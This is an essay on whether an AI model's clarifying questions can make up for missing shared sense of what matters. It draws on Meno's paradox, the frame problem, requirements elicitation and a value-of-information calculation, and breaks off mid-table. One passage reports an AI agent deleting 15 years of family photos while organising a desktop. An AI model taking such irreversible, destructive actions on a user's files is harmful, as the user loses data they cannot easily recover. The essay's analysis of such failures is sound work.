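# Whether asking questions can substitute for shared judgments of relevance

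## What it means to ask instead of already knowing what matters

Anyone who acts on someone else's behalf has to work out what that person cares about. Old friends and close colleagues can often do this without asking, because they already agree on most of what matters. An assistant without that background, whether a hired helper or an AI system, can ask instead, and researchers have worked a good deal on getting AI assistants to do so. Software analysts, who interview customers before they design anything, face much the same task. People still dispute how far asking can make up for that missing background, since choosing a question seems to require some sense of what matters, which the assistant has too little of.

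Suppose a woman asks an assistant to clear her late father's study before she sells the house. The assistant asks when the room has to be empty, how much she can spend, and which pieces of furniture she wants to keep. She answers, and the assistant empties the room on time and under budget. It sends the desk to her flat and eleven boxes of old papers to a recycling plant. She would have kept the papers, because her father had written notes all over them.

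The natural response is that the assistant should have asked. One more question would have taken her a minute, and she would still have made the decision herself. Much AI research starts from the same idea. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, in *Assistance with large language models*, hold that helpfulness requires back-and-forth between the AI and the person it is trying to help. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes clarifying questions as a way to resolve ambiguity and prevent errors. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own affairs, treats asking a clarifying question as generally better for the user than guessing the missing information.

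The assistant in the study asked three sensible questions and got three useful answers, but it never asked about the papers because it took them for waste, like the packaging in the corner. A rule such as "ask whenever you're unsure" would have changed nothing, because the assistant wasn't unsure. A rule to ask more questions would have helped only by luck, since the fourth might have been about something irrelevant, such as the curtains. The scoring in *HumanAgencyBench* reflects this difficulty, because a model loses 4 of 10 points if its questions miss the most critical unknown.

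Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, gave Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent permission to organise his wife's desktop and delete "temporary office files", according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent deleted 15 years of family photos, which Apple Support later helped him restore. In the agent's own account, which Futurism quoted from a screenshot, its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. The case only partly parallels the example, because the mistake was about what a folder contained and nobody had misjudged what a family values. Even so, a question probably wouldn't have saved the photos, since the agent would have asked to delete an empty folder and the answer would presumably have been yes.

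A *relevance judgment* is a judgment that some feature of a situation matters, or doesn't matter, to what should be done. The assistant made one when it treated the annotated papers as rubbish, even if it never considered whether they mattered. An assistant and a person have *shared relevance judgments* when the things they treat as mattering overlap enough for the assistant to act well on the person's behalf. The overlap can be far from complete. The woman's uncle might know nothing about house sales or removal costs and would still have stopped when he saw his brother's handwriting. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues make the general point in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people can leave a great deal unsaid if they share an understanding of what they leave out. Requests between people can usually be short for this reason, and so the woman kept hers short.

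A *clarifying question* is a question about a named matter, put to the person before or during a task ("Do you want to keep the desk?"). An *open invitation* names no particular matter ("Is there something else?"), so it requires the asker to know much less. The assistant could have asked "Is there anything else I should know?" without knowing that handwriting matters to anyone. But the woman would then have had to work out what to mention, and she was thinking about the sale.

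Research on language models tends to be critical of open-ended questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering tasks, notes that users can easily answer "Can you provide more details?" but that the answer gives limited guidance. (A question about the internal state of a cache manager has the opposite problem, since most users couldn't answer it.) *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a system answering a query about a company's operating loss carryforward from a table that covers two years. With ordinary prompting, the model asked for more context, received a slightly reworded query, and gave the wrong figure. A version trained to ask better questions asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure. This is a single exchange, chosen to illustrate the method. Software analysts value open-ended questions more. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements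 Elicitation*, list them as the interview technique for discovering things the analyst doesn't know about, whereas success with known gaps depends on the interview plan. The two views may not conflict, since the table's two years gave the model a specific question to ask, while an analyst meeting a new customer often has no such table.

### Three ways a concern can go unstated

The woman might have left something out for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what sort of question could recover it.

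She might have a *withheld concern*, one she has in mind but did not state. Suppose a drawer of the desk holds letters about her father's debts, and she wants nobody to read them but finds it awkward to say so. A direct question about private papers might bring this out, if she trusts the assistant enough to answer. People also keep quiet about things they think are too obvious to mention.

The annotated papers are an *overlooked concern*, meaning one she did not think of but would recognise if somebody named it. If somebody asked her, "What about papers with his handwriting on them?", she would say at once that she wants them, so the only difficulty is getting somebody to ask.

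An *unformed preference* is not definite until the person sees options or hears a question. Suppose the assistant does save the notes, which could then be bound, scanned, or split between her and her brother. She has no definite preference among these options yet, so she isn't hiding one and hasn't forgotten one.

Earlier writers made these distinctions differently. *Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract for a conference panel on software requirements, says that customers may withhold knowledge deliberately, without realising its value, because they can't put it into words, or because they don't realise they have it. Here, "withhold" applies only to what the person has in mind, because someone who is keeping quiet and someone who hasn't thought of the thing need different help.

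The border is blurry in practice. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) reports a simulated interview with an art historian who wanted software for attributing paintings to artists. He knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in archives called photo libraries, but he didn't think this was relevant to the system. It came out when the analyst, wrongly assuming that the pictures were all digital, asked whether the files were .jpg or .tiff. The historian knew the fact but hadn't connected it with the task, which is close to overlooking a concern. An asker can therefore sometimes uncover a concern without naming it, if the question is about something closely related and the person says more than the question strictly requires.

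Asking can also fail because the person hasn't formed a preference yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small formal model of this. At any point in a conversation, the person has a set *I* of wishes she has already formed and a set *R* of refinements she hasn't formed but could adopt if the conversation brought them up. She can state only what is in *I*. Each reply from the assistant adds to *I* the members of *R* that it engaged, either by asking about them directly or by showing her a draft that contains them. Someone who knows only that she wants a pet in a poem can't answer "what type of pet?", but if she is shown a cat, she may realise that a cat is what she wanted. In the study, the question "What would you like done with the notes?" would probably get a shrug, but showing a scanned page next to a bound sample might lead to a decision.

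The model assumes that she was already inclined towards the cat. Kim and colleagues admit that real users may start with no inclination and form their wishes entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. In that case, the assistant partly creates the preference it was trying to discover.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that follow-up questions that look alike often address different gaps. A gap is "underexpressed" when the user has a specific answer in mind that has not come across, which is close to a withheld concern. It is "indeterminate" when the user would accept some alternatives and reject others but works out the condition along the way, which is close to an unformed preference. It is "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice will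 do, such as the order in which the boxes go down the stairs, and asking about it wastes the user's time. The overlooked concern fits awkwardly into this scheme, because the woman had no answer about the notes in mind but wouldn't have needed to form one. All of these cases look the same to the assistant, since she has said nothing in any of them.

An *unknown unknown* is a consideration that would matter to the person but that she does not know to mention. This includes concerns she has overlooked and things she has never known about, such as a share certificate that her father slipped into an atlas. It excludes concerns she is withholding, since she knows about them and could mention them. An unformed preference counts only if she doesn't know there is something to decide, as with the certificate. Her indecision about the notes may not count, since she may be aware of it.

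If the assistant takes into account that people hide documents in books, it can ask about this, or just look. If the assistant misses this consideration too, neither of them can raise it. Ferrari and colleagues reserve the term "unknown unknown" for this harder case, where both customer and analyst are unaware of something relevant. In their example, an interview about a smart elevator covered many functional and safety matters, but neither side raised the system's certification because neither knew about it. For such gaps, they send the analyst to another person or a document. Sutcliffe and Sawyer concluded their survey of elicitation techniques by saying that there was no "silver bullet" for unknown unknowns.

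### What an assistant has to judge in order to ask

To ask questions, an assistant has to notice that there is something to ask, choose what to ask about and which options to offer, work out what else the answer affects, and decide when to stop asking. It can do well at one of these four judgments and badly at another.

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) gives a well-known earlier and shorter breakdown of the task: deciding when clarification is needed, deciding what to ask, and responding accurately with the new information. Zhang and Choi concentrated on the first and last parts, so they gave the program that wrote the questions a list of possible interpretations in advance. This is a fair way to isolate a research problem, but it removes the difficulty in the study, where nobody had listed "some of this paper is precious" as a possible interpretation.

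A system must recognise that information is missing before it can ask for it, and systems often fail to do so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, AI systems that search for material and write long answers, on queries with key information missing. The researchers sorted the responses by whether the agent answered without recognising the gap, recognised it and stated an assumption, or asked the user. For every agent, the most common outcome was failure to recognise the gap. The researchers acknowledge that some of the unrecognised gaps may have been mild enough for the agent to infer a plausible reading, but answer quality fell for a large proportion of the incomplete queries.

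An assistant that asks many questions may still learn little, because it can ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% targeted a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

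The options a question offers matter as much as its subject. "Shall I shred the papers or recycle them?" is about the right boxes, but either answer destroys the notes. In one failure from *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent was right to ask about the year, and listing the years available on the site might have prevented the failures.

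In some tests, the model doesn't have to judge for itself whether information is missing or what to ask about. In part of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents on long tasks should ask questions, researchers tell the model in the prompt that critical information may be missing and that it should ask for it. When the model asks, a simulated user provides the text that the researchers removed from the task. This design makes sense for a study of timing, but a good score is little evidence that the same model would have noticed the gap unprompted or known what to ask about.

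Working out what else an answer bears on gets less attention. Suppose the woman says, "Keep the desk, he wrote at it every night for forty years." This settles what happens to the desk, but it is also a strong hint about the papers. Zhang and Choi assume, for simplicity, that each possible answer matches exactly one correct output, which leaves no room for an answer that changes the rest of the job. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closer, noting that a question of little value in itself may still be worth asking because the answer makes a useful later question possible. The assistant still has to notice what the answer implies, though, and it gains very little from a good question if it treats the remark as being only about furniture.

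An assistant also has to decide when to stop asking, without knowing in advance when the person will lose patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes training an assistant with simulated users whose willingness to answer is limited and unknown to it, then testing it with real users who decide for themselves when they have had enough. Formal models weigh a further question by its *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after an answer compared with deciding without it. When the assistant stopped after three questions in the study, it treated everything else in the room as not worth asking about. Stopping after thirty would have required the same kind of guess about less of the room.

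### Three positions on what asking can do

On one view, asking questions replaces shared judgments of relevance. Even if the assistant starts with no idea of what families keep, it can find out whatever it needs by asking a patient person enough well-ordered questions. Shared background, on this view, only saves time.

A more moderate view is that asking reduces how much the assistant and the user must already agree on what matters. The assistant still needs a rough sense of this, such as knowing that people often want a dead parent's handwriting, but it can ask which notes they want and who should have them. The less it knows beforehand, the more it has to ask, and if it knows too little, its questions stop helping because it asks about the wrong things.

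Sceptics hold that asking only moves the need for a judgment of relevance elsewhere. When an assistant asks about the notes, the question already depends on a judgment that notes might matter. That judgment came from the assistant, a designer, a checklist, or the woman herself in reply to an open invitation. This position rests on the regress argument that choosing a question requires a relevance judgment, so questions cannot be the source of all relevance judgments.

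People with any of these views can agree that the assistant should have asked about the papers, but they disagree about what it would have needed to know already to think of asking.

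## The argument that a question presupposes a sense of what matters

The assistant in the study asked about furniture because it already took furniture to be something people keep. It couldn't have got that idea from the woman's answers, since it hadn't asked her anything yet. The regress argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. A clarifying question names a matter, and the assistant has to pick that matter out of all the ones it could ask about.
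2. Unless the assistant picks by luck, or goes through every possible matter in turn, picking takes a relevance judgment. The assistant has to judge that this matter might affect what should be done.
3. The assistant either had that judgment before it asked anything or took it from the answer to an earlier question.
4. Choosing the earlier question took a relevance judgment too, and the assistant has asked only so many questions, so one of them came first.
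5. Therefore the judgment behind that first question did not come from an answer, and questions cannot be the source of all the assistant's relevance judgments.

The *weak form* of the argument is that an assistant needs some sense of what matters before it can ask a question. The *strong form* is that asking is useless unless the assistant and the person already agree completely about what matters. The strong form needs an extra premise, that the judgment the assistant needs before it can ask is the same judgment it hoped to get from the answer. If it had to know that the father's notes matter before it could ask whether they do, the question would be pointless.

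Stated like that, the extra premise looks wrong, because someone can suspect that the notes might matter without knowing that they do. But a puzzle very like the strong form goes back to Plato, and some people have found it convincing.

### Meno's paradox

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates and Meno try to define virtue. After his definitions repeatedly fail, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know what it is. In the translation printed in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3*, Socrates restates this as a dilemma. Nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to inquire about.

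Meno also asks how Socrates would recognise the right answer if he found it. An assistant faces the same difficulty when an answer about the desk is also relevant to the papers.

Socrates replies that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is remembering. To demonstrate, he questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. A square with sides of two feet has an area of four square feet, and Socrates asks what side would give an area of eight. The boy says four feet, which gives sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each. The diagonals enclose half of each square, so they form a new square with an area of eight. The boy agrees to each step, and Socrates insists that he has only asked questions and taught the boy nothing.

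Socrates, however, drew the diagonal. The boy never suggested it and might have kept trying different lengths. The questions worked because Socrates already knew which line mattered, as a defender of the regress argument would expect. The assistant in the study is worse off than Socrates because it has no information about where to look. The weak form holds even on the theory of recollection, since the questions bring out knowledge that the soul already had.

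Socrates also says that the boy would never have tried to learn the answer while he thought he knew it. The same applies to the assistant, which had no doubt that the papers were waste.

The same scene counts against the strong form. The boy didn't know the answer, but he had what Socrates calls "true notions" about it. He knew what a square is, he could multiply, and he could see that sixteen was too many. That was enough for him to follow the questions and reject his own guesses. A translator's note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* suggests that an earlier Greek phrase meaning "absolutely nothing at all" hints at the issue Meno is about to raise, which is whether knowing is all or nothing. The dilemma works only if knowing is all or nothing, because someone who knows part of a subject can inquire into the rest.

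### The frame problem

According to the regress argument, the only way to ask questions without judging relevance is to ask about everything. When early AI researchers tried to make machines reason about their own actions, they found that this approach worked badly.

The name "frame problem" comes from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who described a narrow problem in logic in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. But in ordinary logic, the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

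The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action doesn't change. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a programmer needs almost *M* × *N* axioms for *M* actions and *N* properties, or nearly 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties. Logicians avoided this by formalising a default assumption that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. This required new kinds of logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, and the narrow problem is now more or less solved.

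Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how anyone manages to consider only what is relevant without first considering everything else. No solution is generally accepted. Dennett introduces the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it didn't work out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

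Its designers conclude that a robot should deduce the side effects of its plans, and they build R1D1 to do so. R1D1 thinks of the same plan and starts by proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels.

The designers then decide that the robot must tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the latter. Their next model, R2D1, labels each implication accordingly. When the designers shout at it for sitting idle outside the room, it explains that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

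R2D1 may have labelled every implication correctly, but it had to look at each one to label it, so the labels saved no time. Dennett cites a related point by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky about systems that reason by logical deduction. If a programmer adds axioms about relevance to such a system, it still derives all the useless conclusions, along with statements about how irrelevant they are. Designers need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

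An assistant that asks questions can fail in the same three ways as the robots R1, R1D1 and R2D1. The one in the study behaved like R1. It may have seen the handwriting, but it never connected it with the plan to recycle the boxes. An assistant like R1D1 would ask the woman about every pen, whether the books should stay in order, and whether she minds the marks that the desk will leave on the carpet. An assistant like R2D1 would spare her these questions by going through the possible ones on its own and marking each as not worth asking, but it would not finish before the house was sold. A faster machine would get through more questions, but they have no natural end, because even a single sheet of paper has a weight, a smell, a scrap value and a date as well as writing.

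McCarthy made a similar point with an old puzzle, which Dennett retells. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the puzzler excludes bridges, he suggests a helicopter. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or a sea monster may swallow it. The puzzle leaves all these possibilities open, so he could ask about such things forever and learn nothing useful.

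More information wouldn't have saved the robots either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.7864 probability that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to pick out the probability about the bomb. Likewise, if a woman with endless patience answered ten thousand questions about the study, the assistant would still have to work out which answers mattered.

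Telling the assistant to stick to what is relevant to the task doesn't help much, because what is relevant varies with the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a teacup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. So the robot has to recognise which situation it is in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it can do this only by picking out relevant features within some wider situation, which leads to "a regress of contexts". Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, held that no limit set in advance on what to consider will do, because anything could turn out to be relevant, a difficulty he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

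It's less clear how much of this applies to current AI systems. The robots store facts as separate sentences and examine them one by one, which a language model does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the frame problem gets much of its importance from this older picture of the mind, though some philosophers argue that it arises for neural networks too. It also points out that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. But the search engine can't work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up. Similarly, a modern assistant might think of ten sensible questions about a dead man's study almost at once and still not ask about the papers.

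### Knowing enough to ask

Psychologists have tested a version of the regress argument on people. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, started from something they had seen at a beginners' seminar on computer techniques. The beginners asked few questions, while the more expert programmers asked many and eventually took over the discussion. Miyake and Norman suggested that a complete novice lacks the framework for forming a question, whereas an expert has no gaps to ask about. If so, people would ask most when the material is a little beyond what they know.

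They recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of one text editor. Everyone then read a manual for a different editor, called NED, and spoke their thoughts and questions aloud. Half of each group got an easy manual in plain language, and the rest got a hard one written for experienced readers.

With the easy manual, novices asked 20.9 questions on average and trained learners asked 6.5. With the hard manual, trained learners asked more, as predicted, averaging 19.1 questions to the novices' 16.2. This second gap is small relative to the variation within each group (the standard deviations were about 10). It looks larger after adjusting for how talkative each person had been in an earlier task, which changes the averages to 1.5 for novices and 2.2 for trained learners.

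Norman (2015), in *In memory of Naomi Miyake*, credits Miyake with the idea and the work, and jokes that anyone who has read the paper's title need not read the paper. But the title overstates the results. Novices with the hard manual knew nothing about text editors and still asked about 16 questions each, covering 12 or 13 different concepts. The manual's difficulty reduced their questions by less than a quarter. This supports the claim that background knowledge affects how much people ask, but counts against the claim that people without it can't ask at all.

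The experiment counted questions without measuring how useful they were. Miyake and Norman give "Is NED a person?" as an example of a learner's question. The learner was badly confused, but a one-word answer would have cleared up the confusion, and better questions might have followed. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because the experimenter never answered questions about the manual. The learners also had an advantage over the assistant in the study. Each card of the manual showed them unfamiliar words, so they always had something to ask about, whereas the woman's request didn't mention papers.

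### The frame problem as an alignment problem

Some philosophers have used the frame problem to criticise whole approaches to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* argues that the frame problem and the alignment problem are "all but identical". An AI system that solves climate change by getting rid of people has solved the problem it was given but missed what was relevant about it. On this view, the task of alignment is to make what is relevant to humans relevant to AI.

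The argument draws on enactivism, a school in cognitive science that explains minds through the way living things keep themselves alive. A cell has to take in some substances and expel others or it will die, so some things matter to it simply because of what it is. Cannon infers from this that an entity's values depend on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on what kind of being it is. Cannon concludes that beings of a similar kind will share values, so the way to align AI is to make it as much like us as possible, with a body and a precarious existence in a physical and social world.

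Cannon applies this argument to machines that ask questions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that start out uncertain about what people want. They would learn from human behaviour, ask permission, and let people switch them off. Cannon accepts that such a machine wouldn't recklessly pursue a goal it doesn't fully understand, but objects that nothing guarantees it would ever come to understand more. The assistant in the study could have asked, "May I clear the remaining boxes now?" The woman would probably have agreed, and the assistant would have learned nothing about the notes.

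That objection has some force, but the proposed solution doesn't follow from it. Even if what matters to a being depends on the kind of being it is, two very different kinds might still have a good deal in common. More importantly, the assistant only needs to know that the notes matter to her, even if they don't matter to it. A vet can know what matters to a horse without being anything like one. Similarity also isn't enough, as Cannon admits, since humans are very alike and have still built nuclear weapons to use on each other. A person clearing the house could easily have thrown the papers out too.

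Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, uses a similar argument against writing a fixed set of values into an AI system. The paper argues that this approach is unstable because of the frame problem, the gap between facts and values, and the variety of human values. If that's right, it may be a reason to ask more, since a system without a fixed list has to find out what people want in some other way. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* goes further, arguing that communication in language is necessary for robust alignment, partly because the alignment problem arises when one side has information that the other lacks. The weak form of the regress argument is compatible with this, since talking to people may be indispensable even though it can't supply everything.

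### Replies to the argument

**A little knowledge is enough to ask.** A detective who doesn't know who committed a murder can sensibly ask who did, but it would be odd to ask without enough evidence to know that there had been a murder. Willard-Kyle uses this example in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* to argue that people should inquire into a question only if they know that it has a true answer and don't already know the complete answer. People can often meet both requirements, so inquiry is possible, contrary to the dilemma in *Meno*.

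By this standard, the assistant was in a position to ask about the papers. It could know that "Does she want any of these?" has a true answer without knowing anything about families. But the same is true of "Does she want the carpet tacks?" and countless other questions. A defender of the regress argument can therefore accept the norm and reply that it determines which questions the assistant may ask but doesn't help it choose among them.

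Willard-Kyle also describes a view of questions that makes this reply more precise. On this view, a question divides the possibilities into cells, and a complete answer picks out one of them. If someone asks which of the three Stooges (Moe, Larry and Curly) were at a party, there are eight cells, from none of them to all three. "Which do you want to keep: the desk, the chair or the bookcase?" also has eight possible answers. The question is worth asking because the assistant may not know which is correct. But none of the eight covers the papers, so the woman could answer completely and truthfully and the boxes could still go to the recycling plant. The assistant had already judged what was relevant when it chose which possibilities the question would distinguish.

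So partial knowledge defeats the strong form of the argument and leaves the weak form alone. (The norm itself may be too strict for assistants. "How would you like the notes bound?" might have no true answer until the woman has seen some samples, but it could still be a useful thing to ask. Willard-Kyle is concerned with what a person should wonder about, which is a different matter from helping someone else decide.)

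The regress argument starts from the claim that a question names a subject, but "Is there something else?" doesn't name one. The woman judges what is relevant, and the assistant learns it from her. Norman describes how Miyake, in her doctoral work, asked people how a sewing machine works and then kept asking why. Someone who knows nothing about sewing machines can do that, because each "why" is about the previous answer.

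This is the most damaging reply to the argument as it stands, because it shows that an assistant can get relevance judgments by asking, without first having one about the subject. The defender can then claim only that somebody must supply them. That still matters in practice, because the woman can't mention a concern she has overlooked, such as the papers. Experiments would have to show how often open invitations succeed. The assistant also has to understand her answer. If she said, "Just be careful with anything personal," it would need some idea of what people count as personal before it could apply this to eleven boxes of paper. She will also eventually run out of things to say, as even the experts on sewing machines did when Miyake kept asking why.

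**The regress can end in a disposition.** The woman's uncle would have stopped when he saw his brother's handwriting, without first asking himself whether handwriting was relevant or how he knew. If noticing what matters always took further reasoning, people couldn't do it either, so the chain of judgments must end in something that isn't reasoning. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, considers a proposal that emotions play this role in nature by quickly drawing attention to the features of a situation that matter. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behaviour is always guided by internal representations of the world. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a habit acquired in training, such as slowing down whenever a job involves a dead person's belongings.

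This reply removes the infinite regress, but the weak form of the argument never depended on one. The weak form is only the claim that some relevance judgments have to come from a source other than questions, and a trained disposition is such a source. A relevance judgment needn't be conscious, so a defender of the weak form can count the uncle's reaction as one.

Such dispositions may also cope poorly with the unexpected. Dennett discusses early attempts to build them by hand, in which programmers gave a system a stock of stereotyped situations and instructions about what to notice in each. In effect, the programmers tried to solve the relevance problems in advance. These systems did reasonably well while the world matched the stereotypes. When it didn't, they failed as insects do when their instincts don't fit the situation, and a designer had to fix them. Modern training covers far more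 situations than a programmer could write down, and it may generalise much better. But a disposition to keep photographs and jewellery would have saved the notes only if it extended to things that look like waste paper.

An assistant's sense of what matters only has to overlap with a person's enough for the assistant to be useful. People also forget things and throw out the wrong boxes, but they can still help each other. An assistant could share most of a person's sense of what matters and ask about part of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply to the frame problem, that rational agents have limited time and have to stop thinking at some point, even if they sometimes stop too early.

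Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where to stop. Saying that an agent considers only some of what it knows leaves open how it selects the right part. Saying that it asks questions likewise leaves open how it selects the right ones. What counts as "good enough" depends on the task, and an assistant that lacks some concern usually can't tell on its own that the concern is missing. Dennett suggests that people avoid disasters less by planning well than by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking their progress often. Even then, he adds, they have to know enough to remember the right story at the right time.

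The defender is asking for too much. We can find out whether an assistant selects what is relevant well enough for a certain job without explaining how people do it. A removal firm, for example, can count how often its customers complain. An explanation would be valuable, particularly for tasks unlike any the assistant has done before, but lacking one doesn't show that the overlap is insufficient.

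### Misjudging when to ask

Some alignment researchers use a narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge. An assistant that recycles the papers because it mistakenly believes the woman would want this is still aligned in the narrow sense.

On this view, whether to ask is another judgment the assistant tries to get right. It estimates how much the decision matters to the woman, how likely its current guess is to be correct, and how much a question would annoy her. It can get any of these wrong, and might, for instance, avoid interrupting her when she would have welcomed it. This view can accommodate the regress argument without treating it as fatal, because the assistant starts with some fallible judgments about what matters and uses them to decide what to ask.

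If an assistant doesn't recognise that a decision is important, it sees no benefit in asking about it and so doesn't ask, even if its motives are good. Researchers have disagreed about how serious this is. Some maintain that it's an ordinary error, because the assistant isn't resisting control and would stop if the woman told it to, and because no assistant will ever know every relevant fact. Others reply that an AI system may start out very unlike a human mind, without much of what people use to understand each other. If it understands its user less well than a human helper would, they argue, it will either have to refuse many tasks or make more mistakes than the human. The first group answers that understanding the user is only one of several things that make an assistant safe, and that a system with human-level abilities overall might understand people perfectly well.

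Part of this disagreement is about whether to call the failure one of alignment or of competence, which is unlikely to matter to the woman. A more practical dispute is whether an assistant can easily spot important decisions. One suggestion is that it should check with the person before doing anything irreversible or using a lot of resources. An assistant needs great sophistication to judge whether a permanent, binding agreement is a good one, but very little to notice that it's permanent, so it could know that it should ask well before it could work out the right answer.

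The objection is that whether an action counts as reversible depends on what one cares about. Recycling the packaging in the corner is as permanent as recycling the papers, but nobody minds losing that exact cardboard. If the assistant asks about every permanent change, it ends up like R1D1, but if it asks only about those that matter, it still needs the relevance judgment that asking was supposed to replace.

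The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the rule useless. Eleven boxes are hard to miss, so a rule to check before disposing of anything in bulk would have led the assistant to ask about them, even if it understood nothing about grief or handwriting. Whether asking would have saved the notes depends on the wording. If the assistant had asked about "eleven boxes of old papers", the woman might have thought of electricity bills and said yes. "Eleven boxes of papers, many with handwriting in the margins" would probably have made her stop, but to write that, the assistant would have had to think the handwriting worth mentioning.

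### What the argument establishes

The strong form of the argument fails even in the example that seemed to support it. The assistant and the woman didn't completely agree about what mattered, but the assistant still got three useful answers and did the job better as a result.

Asking can bring up matters the assistant didn't have in mind, because people sometimes say more than a question requires. The art historian did this when the analyst asked about file formats, and the woman might have done the same if she had explained why she wanted the desk. Open invitations can also add new matters. A defender might still claim that asking can only fill in details about matters the assistant already has in mind. That would explain why the questions about the date, the budget and the furniture went well and nobody mentioned the papers, but these other cases show that it isn't true in general.

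Only the weak form of the argument remains. An assistant with no sense of what matters couldn't choose a sensible clarifying question or make use of the answer to an open invitation. None of the replies to the argument overturns this, and most implicitly accept it. But the weak form doesn't specify how much an assistant needs to start with, and in some cases it may be very little. The notes would probably have survived if the assistant had held one more belief, that families sometimes want papers that look worthless to everyone else. It wouldn't have needed to know anything about this woman or her father, and the same belief would have prompted a useful question in many other households.

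## Formal models of when a question is worth asking

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, lets us calculate how strongly the assistant in the study would have had to suspect that the notes mattered before it was worth asking about them. The calculation also shows what else an assistant needs before it can estimate the value of a question.

The value of information, or the expected gain from hearing an answer before deciding, has a simple formula:

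*V* = Σ *P*(*o*) × max E[*U*(*a*) | *o*] − max E[*U*(*a*)]

The sum runs over the possible answers *o*, and *P*(*o*) is the probability of each. *U*(*a*) is how good action *a* turns out to be for the person, E is the expected value, and each "max" picks the best action given what the assistant knows at that point. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses this formula for image generation. If someone requests a picture of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture will advertise furniture, asking about the table is probably worth more.

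A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. Leaving aside the burden of asking it, its value can't be negative, since the assistant could always ignore the answer.

### The calculation for the study

Suppose the assistant can either recycle all the papers or put them in storage. Recycling them is worth 10 to the woman if the notes don't matter to her and −30 if they do. Storing them is worth 6 either way, because she keeps everything but has to pay for storage. Asking her a question subtracts 1, because it takes her time and attention. Let *p* be the assistant's probability that the notes matter.

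Recycling without asking has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*, which beats storage when *p* is below 0.1. If the assistant asks and gets a correct answer, it stores the papers when the notes matter and recycles them when they don't, for an expected value of 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 4*p*.

| *p* | Recycle | Store | Choose after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
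| 0.01 | 9.6 | 6 | 9.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | −22 | 6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

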